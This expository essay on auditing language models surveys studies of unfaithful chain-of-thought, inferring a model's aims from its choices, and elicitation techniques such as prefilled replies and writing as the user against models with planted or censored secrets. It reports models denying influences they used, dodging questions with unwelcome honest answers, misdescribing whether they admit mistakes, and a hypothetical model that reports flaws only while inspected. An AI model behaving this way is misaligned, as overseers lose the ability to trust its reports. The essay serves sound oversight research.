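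Repeated runs can help separate the two. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, generated 128 responses to each cued question from three small models and examined those that switched to the cued answer. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 tries on nearly 90% of questions. Two Llama models from Meta did so on fewer than 50%. When data tags or black squares marked the answer, further tries made little difference.

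An occasional mention shows that a model can report the professor's influence. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions are due to incompleteness, since a short text can't list everything that affected a decision. But their measure requires only one mention in 16 tries. If the chance of a mention were the same on every question, 13% per try would be enough to reach 90%, and someone who read a single explanation would usually not learn about the professor. The results for the tags and squares remain ambiguous, because the models may have been unable to report these influences or may have consistently left them out.

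Some explanations contradict what the model does, which is worse than omitting an influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a small Qwen model had to choose the main selling point for a privacy app that secretly collects user data, and the prompt warned that weak downloads could harm its promotion. The model reasoned that it must refuse to win downloads by deception, then advertised the app's privacy. Incompleteness is a poor excuse for such contradictions. Still, one such answer doesn't prove that the pressure caused it, since the model might have advertised privacy anyway.

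A cue may also leave no trace because the model can use it without writing anything down, as when it chooses the professor's answer. Guan and colleagues compare this to skipping the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, which loses nothing for a reader who already knows the answer. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had more difficulty evading monitors when the task required written reasoning. Low acknowledgement of simple cues is therefore weak evidence about a sabotage plan with many steps, which a model would probably have to work out in text. It is better evidence about simple motives that require no calculation, such as the auditor's model favouring its own programs.

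Zaman and Srivastava also found that a cue can influence an answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it. They replaced chains of thought that didn't mention the cue with three dots each. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had contributed to them. This supports using chains of thought as explanations, but a reader still wouldn't learn what the cue was.

### When the test looks like a test

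A remark about a stolen answer key is an obvious sign of an experiment. A model that recognises this might mention the remark because it expects someone to check, or might avoid following it. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because the remark appears in only one of the two conditions. The experiment still measures the remark's effect in that test, but the result may not hold in ordinary use.

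Evidence from questions without planted cues partly answers this objection. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistent reasoning on standard test questions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answers yes again when the rivers are swapped, and gives a different argument each time. Both questions look ordinary, but at least one of the arguments can't be the real basis for the answer. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. This approach shows that an explanation is unreliable but doesn't identify what influenced the answer.

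Realistic changes to the input can show both that a detail influences a model's decisions and that the model rarely mentions it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 93 approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

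### Influences nobody thought to vary

An experiment can detect a detail's influence only if someone changes that detail. Arcuschin and colleagues relied less on human guesses by having a language model read 30 inputs from each task and suggest details that might matter. The system then wrote versions of each application with and without the detail, and counted the decisions that changed. If the detail made no difference, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. Testing 100 details at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false discoveries, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of details tested.

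They applied this to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Several models favoured women and applicants whose names suggested they were Black, in most cases by about three to five percentage points, and usually didn't cite gender or race. The search also found influences that earlier manual studies hadn't covered, including Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing.

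Automation makes the list of candidates longer, but the list is still incomplete because the language model can suggest only details that it identifies in the inputs as relevant. The comparison also measures only the net effect. If the security comment turned 50 noes into yeses and 50 yeses into noes, the total would stay the same and the auditor would see no influence. A search that changes one detail at a time could also miss a detail that matters only in combination with another.

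The method also can't detect causes that no edit to the input removes. Suppose training gave the model a general reluctance to call any program flawed. The auditor could change the comments, the stated author and the wording of the question, but the reluctance would still make the model call the program flawed less often in every version.

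## What a system's choices show about its beliefs and aims

An auditor who suspects that a model is generally reluctant to call programs flawed can watch what it does with the programs instead of asking about them. Choices are the main evidence left when a system reports nothing, or when nobody trusts its reports. An auditor using a shadow variable still needs some honest answers to learn how often the model adds a safety check to a program it considers flawed. Without any honest answers, the auditor needs a theory of how the model's choices follow from its beliefs and aims.

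Suppose the model adds the check whenever the expected damage from a flaw exceeds the burden of the check. Let b be the model's probability that the program is flawed, and let L be the damage from a flaw divided by the burden of the check. The model then adds the check when b × L > 1. Adding the check shows only that b × L is above 1, which is true both when the model rates a flaw as unlikely but serious (b = 0.1, L = 20) and when it rates a flaw as likely but minor (b = 0.6, L = 2).

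If the auditor knew L, they could use the same choices to estimate b. Suppose the model adds the check when the application will guard bank accounts (L = 20) but leaves it out when the application is a game (L = 5). Then b lies between 5% (1/20) and 20% (1/5). This reasoning fails if the model gives flaws less weight than the auditor assumes. A model that aimed to preserve the flaw would leave out the check even if it were certain the flaw existed.

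### Telling aims from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how far this ambiguity extends. Their argument is about people but applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees the behaviour p(R) and wants to recover R.

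For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. Suppose the auditor's model approves every program it wrote. It may aim to get its programs approved and act competently. But it may also have no aim and approve them out of fixed habit, or aim to get them rejected and always take the worst possible action for that aim.

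Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last one, absurd as it sounds. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the aim and the planner adds only a few characters to the program, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The fixed habit is among the simplest explanations of all, whereas a realistic account of a person has to include many particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last claim but don't prove it, and their results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define exactly.

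More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes an observer who can predict the agent perfectly. The observer needs an assumption about which aims are plausible or what counts as a mistake. People share many such assumptions, which is why they often agree about what someone else wants. Knowing how an AI system was trained can supply some of them. A model rewarded for passing tests more plausibly aims to pass them than to fail them, although training can also produce unintended aims.

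Researchers can also study tasks where they know the best action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this with 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in a simple grid world.

 

The study examines whether the model's poor moves come from wrong beliefs about its position, misplaced preferences or a failure to act on its beliefs or preferences. The moves alone can't separate these causes, so the study also analyses the model's activations.

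### Aims that look the same until conditions change

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour. Most assume a particular planner, for example one that always takes the best action. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under such assumptions, even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change any decision in any environment.

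Other differences stay hidden only while conditions stay the same. Suppose the auditor's model can report a flaw in its own program or keep quiet. Reviewers inspect half of the programs afterwards, and the model can't tell which. Two possible aims give these values:

| | Reports, then inspection | Reports, no inspection | Average for reporting | Keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants flaws fixed | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
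| Wants reviewers to see it report | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

A model may want flaws fixed, or it may want reviewers to see it report them. With either aim, reporting is worth 5 on average and silence is worth 3, so the model reports every flaw. If inspections stop, reporting is worth 4 to a model that wants flaws fixed, so it keeps reporting, but 0 to a model that wants reviewers to see it report, so it stops. Reviewers could not have predicted this from the model's record, because it would have reported every flaw with either aim.

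Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result for rewards that depend on an action's outcome. If a new environment changes the probabilities of the outcomes, behaviour in the old one may place no limit on what the affected actions are worth in the new one. An auditor can address this by observing the system in several environments. For example, if reviewers inspected only 10% of the programs, reporting would be worth 4.2 with the first row's values and 1 with the second row's, and the two models would behave differently. But the auditor would have to think of varying the inspection rate, and the model would have to believe the rate it was told.

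An agent's mistakes can help an observer infer how strongly it prefers one option to another. An agent that always picks the better of two options reveals which one it prefers but not by how much. If it errs more often when the options are close in value, the frequency of its errors indicates the size of the difference. Under the standard formula, an option chosen over its rival 73% of the time is worth one unit more, and one chosen 95% of the time is worth about three units more. These numbers depend on the formula. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no simple formula fully captures human behaviour, and that earlier experiments found large errors in the inferred reward when the formula was wrong.

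### Predicting a decision in a new situation

An auditor may not need to know a system's aim if its past behaviour shows what it would do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much past behaviour can show about an agent's future behaviour, under assumptions that favour the observer.

This method assumes that the system acts as if it had a world model, a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. The model describes the system's behaviour mathematically and may not resemble anything inside the machine. The system's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from this model. The system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility, U, which lies between 0 and 1 and which the observer can measure.

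They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed it. This is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment. Under this assumption, the observer knows what the system believes about familiar conditions and is uncertain only about what it believes about new ones.

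The main example is a medical system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. U is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, Z, which the hospital records as 0 or 1. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take another drug that fixes Z at 1. The hospital would like an honest answer about which treatment the system believes is better for these patients.

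Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. The table shows whether each type recovers with treatment 0 and with treatment 1, first under ordinary conditions and then when the drug fixes Z at 1, according to each of two candidate world models.

| Patient type | Ordinary Z | Ordinary conditions (0 / 1) | World model A, Z = 1 (0 / 1) | World model B, Z = 1 (0 / 1) |
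|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both world models fit all the hospital's records, but a system with world model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, while one with world model B would choose treatment 0.

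Bellot and colleagues define a system's preference gap as the difference in expected utility between two decisions, according to the system's own world model. The gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in world model A and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in world model B. One can find the lowest possible gap by splitting the patients into two groups, just as Manski's bounds split questions into answered and refused.

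Types 1 and 4, or 40% of patients, already have Z = 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 cures both types (0.4 of all patients) and treatment 0 cures only type 4 (0.2). The records don't show what would happen to the other 60% if their blood pressure changed. Treatment 1 could therefore cure anywhere from 0.4 to 1 of the new patients, and treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. This gives the lower bounds:

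- Treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- Treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Since both bounds are negative, the hospital can't rule out either choice. The records do contain some information, because without them both bounds would be −1.

### When the observer can rule out a decision

A system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision. This requires an alternative that is better in every world model that fits the data, so the lowest possible preference gap between the two must be above 0. The system is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

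Theorem 1 states exactly when a grounded system is weakly predictable after something fixes Z at a value z. When the system has no other information about the case, it must be true for some pair of decisions d and d* that:

E_d[U | z] × P_d(z) − (E_d*[U | z] × P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0

P_d(z) is the share of past cases with decision d in which Z already had the value z, and E_d[U | z] is the average utility in those cases. The first term is the worst result d could give in the new situation, and the bracket is the best result d* could give. If the worst result for d is better than the best for d*, the system won't choose d*.

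Prediction is easier when the new situation was already common in the old data. Suppose that 90% of patients already had Z = 1, and that treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured a third of them. Treatment 1 would then cure at least 0.9 of the new patients, and treatment 0 at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The gap would be at least 0.5, so the hospital could rule out treatment 0.

The system may also see some context c, such as the patient's age. Let s_d be the share of past cases with decision d that had both this context and the value z, and let m_d be the share in which Z had a different value. The condition becomes:

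s_d × E_d[U | c, z] / (s_d + m_d) > (s_d* × E_d*[U | c, z] + m_d*) / (s_d* + m_d*)

The denominators allow for uncertainty about how many of the other cases would also have the context c once Z is fixed. When the condition fails for every pair of decisions, there are always world models like A and B that fit the data but lead to different choices, so no analysis of the same data could determine the choice.

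### What tightens or loosens the bounds

Data from several environments tighten the bounds, provided the system is grounded in all of them. Suppose a new hospital will control both blood pressure and diet, and we have records from one hospital that controlled only diet and another that controlled only blood pressure. The first hospital's records imply that treatment 1 cures at least 0.6 of patients and treatment 0 at most 0.8. The second hospital's records imply that treatment 1 cures at least 0.3 and treatment 0 at most 0.5. With either set alone, the cure rate for treatment 1 minus that for treatment 0 could be as low as −0.2, so treatment 0 could still be the better choice. Combining the two sets rules out treatment 0, because the difference must then be at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

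At the other extreme, the system may learn that the causes of blood pressure have changed without learning how. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour then contains no information about its choice, and every lower bound is −1. Partial knowledge of the change helps a little. If the system knows that 90% of patients at a new hospital have Z = 1, compared with 40% before, the bounds for those patients are −0.55 and −1.

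The assumptions can also be slightly wrong. When Bellot and colleagues let the system's beliefs about familiar conditions differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the bounds in the main example fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If a system notices only large differences in utility, the worst case for one decision must exceed the best case for the other by a margin.

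An observer can't infer some beliefs from behaviour even when conditions stay the same. One example is whether the system considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a person's expected outcome would be the same if they had belonged to another group. If a decision succeeds for 70% of one group, the difference the system perceives between the two expected outcomes could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range is always 1 wide and always includes 0, because nobody observes the same person as a member of both groups. Behaviour therefore can't show that a system considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly fair.

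Perceived harm is partly bounded. Bellot and colleagues define it as how often, according to the system's world model, a patient whom the chosen treatment fails would have recovered with the alternative. Under ordinary conditions, treatment 1 fails 40% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the harm from choosing treatment 1 lies between 0 and 40%. If the chosen treatment cures a share s and the alternative cures a share s₀, the definition implies:

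max(0, s₀ − s) ≤ harm ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s)

The theorem as printed gives max(0, s + s₀ − 1) and min(s, s₀) instead. Those are the limits on how often both treatments would succeed, and they match the correct limits in this example only because of the numbers it uses.

### When the system pursues a different objective

All these results assume that the observer can measure the utility the system maximises. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues a private objective, U*, while people measure U. If nothing connects the two, the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1, and no inference is possible.

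They then assume that when U = 1, U* is also 1 at least 90% of the time. Treatment 1 is known to cure the 40% of patients in types 1 and 4, so it succeeds by the system's own standard for at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of patients. Treatment 0 could succeed by that standard for everyone, because the assumption doesn't limit U* when U = 0. The lower bounds are therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0 over treatment 1.

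If the observer assumes that U and U* agree only on successes, no level of agreement can rule out a decision, because that decision might always achieve U* = 1. The observer must also assume that they usually agree on failures. If U* is 0 at least 90% of the time when U = 0, treatment 0 succeeds by the private standard for at most 0.82 of the new patients, and the bound improves from −0.64 to −0.46. In the example where 90% of patients already had Z = 1, the same two assumptions give a gap of at least 0.35, which is enough to rule out treatment 0.

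This case matters most for an auditor whose interests differ from the system's. Suppose people measure the security of the finished application, while the model's objective is to get reviewers to approve its programs. As long as reviewers catch every flaw, they approve only secure programs, so both objectives favour the same choices. To predict what happens when reviewers miss flaws, the auditor needs a figure for how closely the objectives agree, but can't measure it because nobody records U*. A system that behaves well to earn trust would make the figure look higher than it is.

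### What language models say they prefer and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express when asked, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, it asks a model whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then tells the model that it controls a trolley heading for five people.

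Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley is still hypothetical, so both answers are stated preferences. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to carry out the one it picked. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between a task and a version of it exactly twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models usually preferred the shorter version more strongly when the task was tedious, even when the output length was the same, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

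Wang and colleagues interpret these choices as an aversion to tedium. But the model may instead expect to make more mistakes in a long list of conversions than in a long list of metaphors, because each conversion is either right or wrong. In that case, the choices would reflect a belief about its own accuracy. Because the model has to perform the task it chooses, its choices are stronger evidence than a stated preference, but they don't show whether it is acting on that belief or on an aim to avoid tedious work.

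Inference from choices also requires reasonably consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For choices between questions from Quora, cycles were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). For professional tasks, the trend was no longer statistically significant after they excluded models that strongly favoured either the first or the second position. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several other studies in which the order of the options, the assigned persona or the method of questioning changed models' choices.

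When a system's choices conflict with its stated preferences, the choices seem to predict its later actions better. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and used the choices to estimate how heavily the models weighed one kind of error against another, such as a false alarm against a missed case. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

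How closely a model's stated preferences match its choices depends partly on whether it may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that allowing neutral answers to the general questions made stated preferences match the forced choices in scenarios much more closely, probably because it removed comparisons on which the models had no real preference. But when the scenarios allowed neutral answers, many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A weak correlation may therefore mean that a model acts against its stated values, or only that it declines to choose.

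*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a questionnaire about values with choices in scenarios, and found only a weak correspondence in both humans and language models. So a gap between a model's stated values and its choices is not enough to show that it is concealing its values.

### Models may not know their own habits

A model may misdescribe itself because it doesn't know how it behaves. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to pick the option that best described their usual behaviour, then compared their answers with what they did on everyday tasks. In 97.9% of answers, the models said they produced complete, usable work, but they did so in 57.0% of the observed cases. Those answers may still be accurate, since a model that does something 57% of the time can correctly call it typical. Their claims about mistakes are harder to defend, because they said they explicitly admit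 mistakes in 96.4% of answers but did so in only 22.9% of the observed cases. Admitting mistakes was the most common response for just one of the 14 models.

These answers could describe how a good assistant should behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers the related explanation that models have a general theory of AI behaviour but little knowledge of themselves. As predictions of a model's behaviour, its answers about itself scored 0.24, its answers about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Averaging over several models might explain part of the 0.35. But each model's answers about itself fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

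In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks, and in separate sessions chose one of two tasks and carried it out. The larger the difference in the ratings, the more often a model chose the task it had rated higher. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two are compatible if models have similar tastes, because a general theory of what AI systems like would then predict each model's choices fairly well. Wang and colleagues did find similar tastes. They ranked types of question by each model's preference, and the median correlation between two models was about 0.79.

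A false self-description is weak evidence that a model is withholding something, because the model may be unable to give a more accurate one. Its past choices may predict its behaviour better than anything it could report.

### Choosing which questions to answer

A model that can choose which questions to answer can avoid a question without refusing it. Wang and colleagues tested for this by offering each model pairs of questions and letting it answer whichever it preferred. All 20 models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because the models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels.

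Someone who saw only the answers would find no refusals and few unwelcome truths. The labels depend on the questions, so an auditor can see them too. If the labels fully explain which questions a model avoids, the unanswered questions are missing at random once the auditor controls for the label. If the model also avoids particular questions because of what its honest answer would be, they are missing not at random. The experiment doesn't record how the models would have answered the questions they passed over, so it can't distinguish these cases.

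## Drawing out the answer by changing how the question is asked

When a model has refused or passed over a question, an auditor can ask again after changing the question, the setting or the model so that the model reports what it otherwise withholds. Researchers call this elicitation. When it works, R changes from 0 to 1, and the auditor has an answer instead of an estimate.

Suppose the auditor asks the 400 refused questions again, but writes the first few words of each reply and lets the model continue. The model answers all of them, 310 with yes and 90 with no. Together with the 100 yeses it gave before, that makes 410 yeses, or 41% of all 1,000 questions. But the opening words may have produced some of these yeses. To find out, the auditor uses the same opening on the 600 questions the model answered before. The 100 yeses stay the same, but 50 of the 500 noes turn into yeses.

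Those 50 noes may have been false denials. If so, and the new answers are all honest, the honest answer is yes to 100 + 50 + 310 = 460 questions, or 46%. Or the opening may push the model into saying yes about a tenth of the programs it considers sound. If it does this equally often for the refused programs, the auditor can correct for it. Let p again be the share of refused questions whose honest answer is yes:

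p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.775

The solution is p = 0.75, which gives 300 yeses among the refused questions and 40% overall. The calculation is the same as for the safety check, with the elicited answer in place of Z. To choose between the two explanations, the auditor could try the opening on programs too simple to contain a flaw. If a tenth of those also get a yes, the opening is probably the cause.

### Why a new answer needs checking

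Language models continue text, and when someone in a text presses a character for a secret, the character usually has one. A model with nothing to hide may therefore invent a secret when pressed. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, asked an ordinary copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about hidden goals. When the prompt pressed for a goal, the model sometimes made one up, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. An auditor who believed these answers would have wrongly concluded that the model had a hidden goal. About 9% of the time, the model's answers matched a trait that researchers had planted in other copies of it, and 6.5% of the time they matched another planted trait.

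The answer may be a guess, since a model with no opinion will still pick yes or no if the auditor forces a choice. It may also echo the prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider it fairly safe to start the model's reply with words that only announce an answer, but warn that an opening containing part of the answer may change what the model believes.

A specific fact that the prompt doesn't contain, such as the name of the Goddess of Democracy, is much better evidence, whatever role the model was playing. A yes or no alone contains no such detail, so the auditor needs controls like the 600 repeated questions.

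Software that detects lies would make checking easier, but it isn't reliable yet. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to detect lies by other models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors did barely better than models that were only prompted to look for lies. Larger prompted models often did better than the trained detectors.

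### Ways of asking differently

The simplest method is to instruct the model to be completely honest. The auditor can also put a series of other questions, each with a truthful answer, before the real one, because language models tend to continue a pattern. For the same reason, the auditor can write the first words of the model's reply. Once the reply has begun as an answer, the model is unlikely to continue it with a refusal.

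Other methods take the model out of its usual role. In a chat program, hidden markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Developers train the model to refuse in the assistant's turns, so it may withhold less elsewhere. The auditor can have it write the user's next message instead, or remove the markers and give it an ordinary document to complete, such as a commentary that criticises a chatbot's evasive answer and stops just before giving a better one.

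An auditor with access to the model's weights can fine-tune it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. This alters the model, but if the examples contain nothing about the subject in question, any facts it then gives about that subject must have been learned before the fine-tuning. Finally, the auditor can ask the model whether an answer it has already given is true.

### Three models with planted secrets

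To find out which methods work, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

- **A hidden word.** The model gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model had to work it out from examples of hints.
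- **An encoded instruction.** The user's message includes an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but won't reveal what it says.
- **The user's gender.** The model gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), for example about how much iron to eat. It denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for, read one exchange with the model together with whatever a method had produced, and guessed the secret. For the encoded instruction it had five guesses. GPT-4 rated how similar each guess was to the real instruction, and the researchers kept the highest rating, so those figures are scores out of 100 and not success rates. These are the results for exchanges that directly demanded the secret:

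| Evidence given to the auditor | Hidden word | Encoded instruction (score) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Reply after many examples of revealed secrets | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| Reply after random noise in the activations | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| Best white-box tool | 4.1% | 52.2 | 87.0% |
| Reply with its opening already written | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
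| Message written as the user | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

A random guess at the user's gender is right half the time. The high scores in that column can't come from an opening that always draws the same answer. Each score is an average over two models, one that treats the user as a woman and one that treats the user as a man, so an opening that drew "woman" from both would score 50%.

The scores for the encoded instruction are less impressive than they look, because the instruction is in the prompt and the base model, Llama 3.3 70B, could already decode some Base64. The opening may simply have led the model to decode text in its prompt, which is easier than getting it to reveal something it learned earlier and withheld.

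Small differences in wording also mattered a great deal for the gender models. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings that did little more than announce that the answer was coming, and their success rates ranged from 45% to 88%. For the encoded instruction, all ten openings scored at least 98%. The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the right answers. An auditor who doesn't know the answer could choose an opening by testing several on a model with a planted secret, but would have to hope that it also works on the model under investigation.

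Every method had trouble extracting the hidden word. Training had suppressed the English word so strongly that the model avoided it even when its reply had already begun to reveal it. Combining the prewritten openings with a request for the word in another language notably improved the results. But the auditor did far better with an ordinary request for a hint, guessing the word from a single reply 42% of the time.

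### Why a refusal may leave nothing to read

The white-box tools in this experiment turn a model's activations into lists of words or descriptions of concepts. When the model was giving hints, these tools raised the auditor's success rate at identifying the hidden word from 42% to as much as 85%. No tool raised it above about 4% when the model was responding to demands for the word.

Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse without using its secret, because it only has to detect that someone is asking for the word. The word is then missing from the activations as well as from the reply. An auditor with white-box access should therefore read the activations while the model is doing something that requires the answer. In the running example, that means reading them while the model builds a program into the larger application, rather than while it refuses to discuss the program.

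With the gender models, by contrast, the best tool did about as well on direct questions (87%) as on ordinary ones (85%). The researchers read the activations at words such as "my" in the user's message. A model trained to adapt its advice to the user's gender probably represents that gender there before it generates a reply, so a later refusal makes little difference to the tool's accuracy.

Tools that produce long lists of words could appear to succeed by suggesting plausible guesses. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, which had no planted secrets. The auditor's success with the hidden word fell from 42% to between 9% and 30%, because irrelevant words misled it. It did no better than chance at identifying the user's gender. It improved slightly only on the encoded instruction, from 24 to 27, which fits the original model's ability to decode some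 Base64. The planted secrets therefore account for nearly all of the tools' success.

The way researchers plant a secret can make the tools seem more effective than they are. Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models in an earlier version of the experiment only on material connected with their secrets. This biased the activations towards the secret, and the tools worked unrealistically well on the hidden word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

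### Censored models

The Qwen3 models are a useful comparison because nobody planted their secrets for an experiment. Casademunt and colleagues set aside ten questions for tuning their methods and tested the two models on the other 90, which cover 12 censored subjects. To obtain reference answers, they had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times and extracted the individual facts. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This left more than 1,500 facts.

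Each Qwen3 model answered every question ten times with each method. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100 and checked the answer against the facts. The table gives the average score and the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
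| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be honest | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| 16 examples of truthful answers | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Starting the reply | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| Writing as the user | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| Completing a document | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated honesty data | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Shifting activations towards truthfulness | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
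| Removing the tendency to refuse | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Almost every method raised the scores, but none removed all the falsehoods or came close to GPT-4.1 mini. Examples of truthful answers worked best on Qwen3-32B, while fine-tuning worked best on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) had found that fine-tuning against deception in general and prompts that encourage honesty worked best on a varied set of lying models, but on Qwen3-VL-8B the honesty prompt raised the score by less than three points.

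Stopping refusals doesn't necessarily produce honest answers. Editing the weights of Qwen3-VL-8B to remove its tendency to refuse cut refusals from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of answers with a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%. This can leave an auditor worse off, since a refusal is at least visible. The smaller model's low rate of falsehoods when it wrote as the user doesn't show success either, because its messages were so short that they mentioned only 9% of the facts.

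The choice of questions affects this comparison. The researchers favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over ones it always refused. They expect that removing the model's tendency to refuse would easily have worked best on those it always refused.

### Honesty or a weaker guard

Some of these methods may work by making a model worse at withholding rather than more honest. When Casademunt and colleagues replaced the examples of truthful answers with random chat, Qwen3-32B's honesty score still rose notably. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a long conversation before the question. Models may have learned to censor themselves mainly in conversations that open with a sensitive question. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and was smaller with 32.

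Fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. Training on ordinary instructions and answers also made the models more truthful, though less than the honesty data did. Training on the same instructions with answers by DeepSeek, another Chinese model, made them less truthful. The choice of training answers can therefore make a model more or less truthful, even when those answers have nothing to do with politics.

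An auditor can use a method without knowing why it works, as long as the facts it draws out are real. None of the methods supplied information about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the models themselves. Casademunt and colleagues also pooled the ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B revealed 26% of the facts without any intervention and 73% after fine-tuning.

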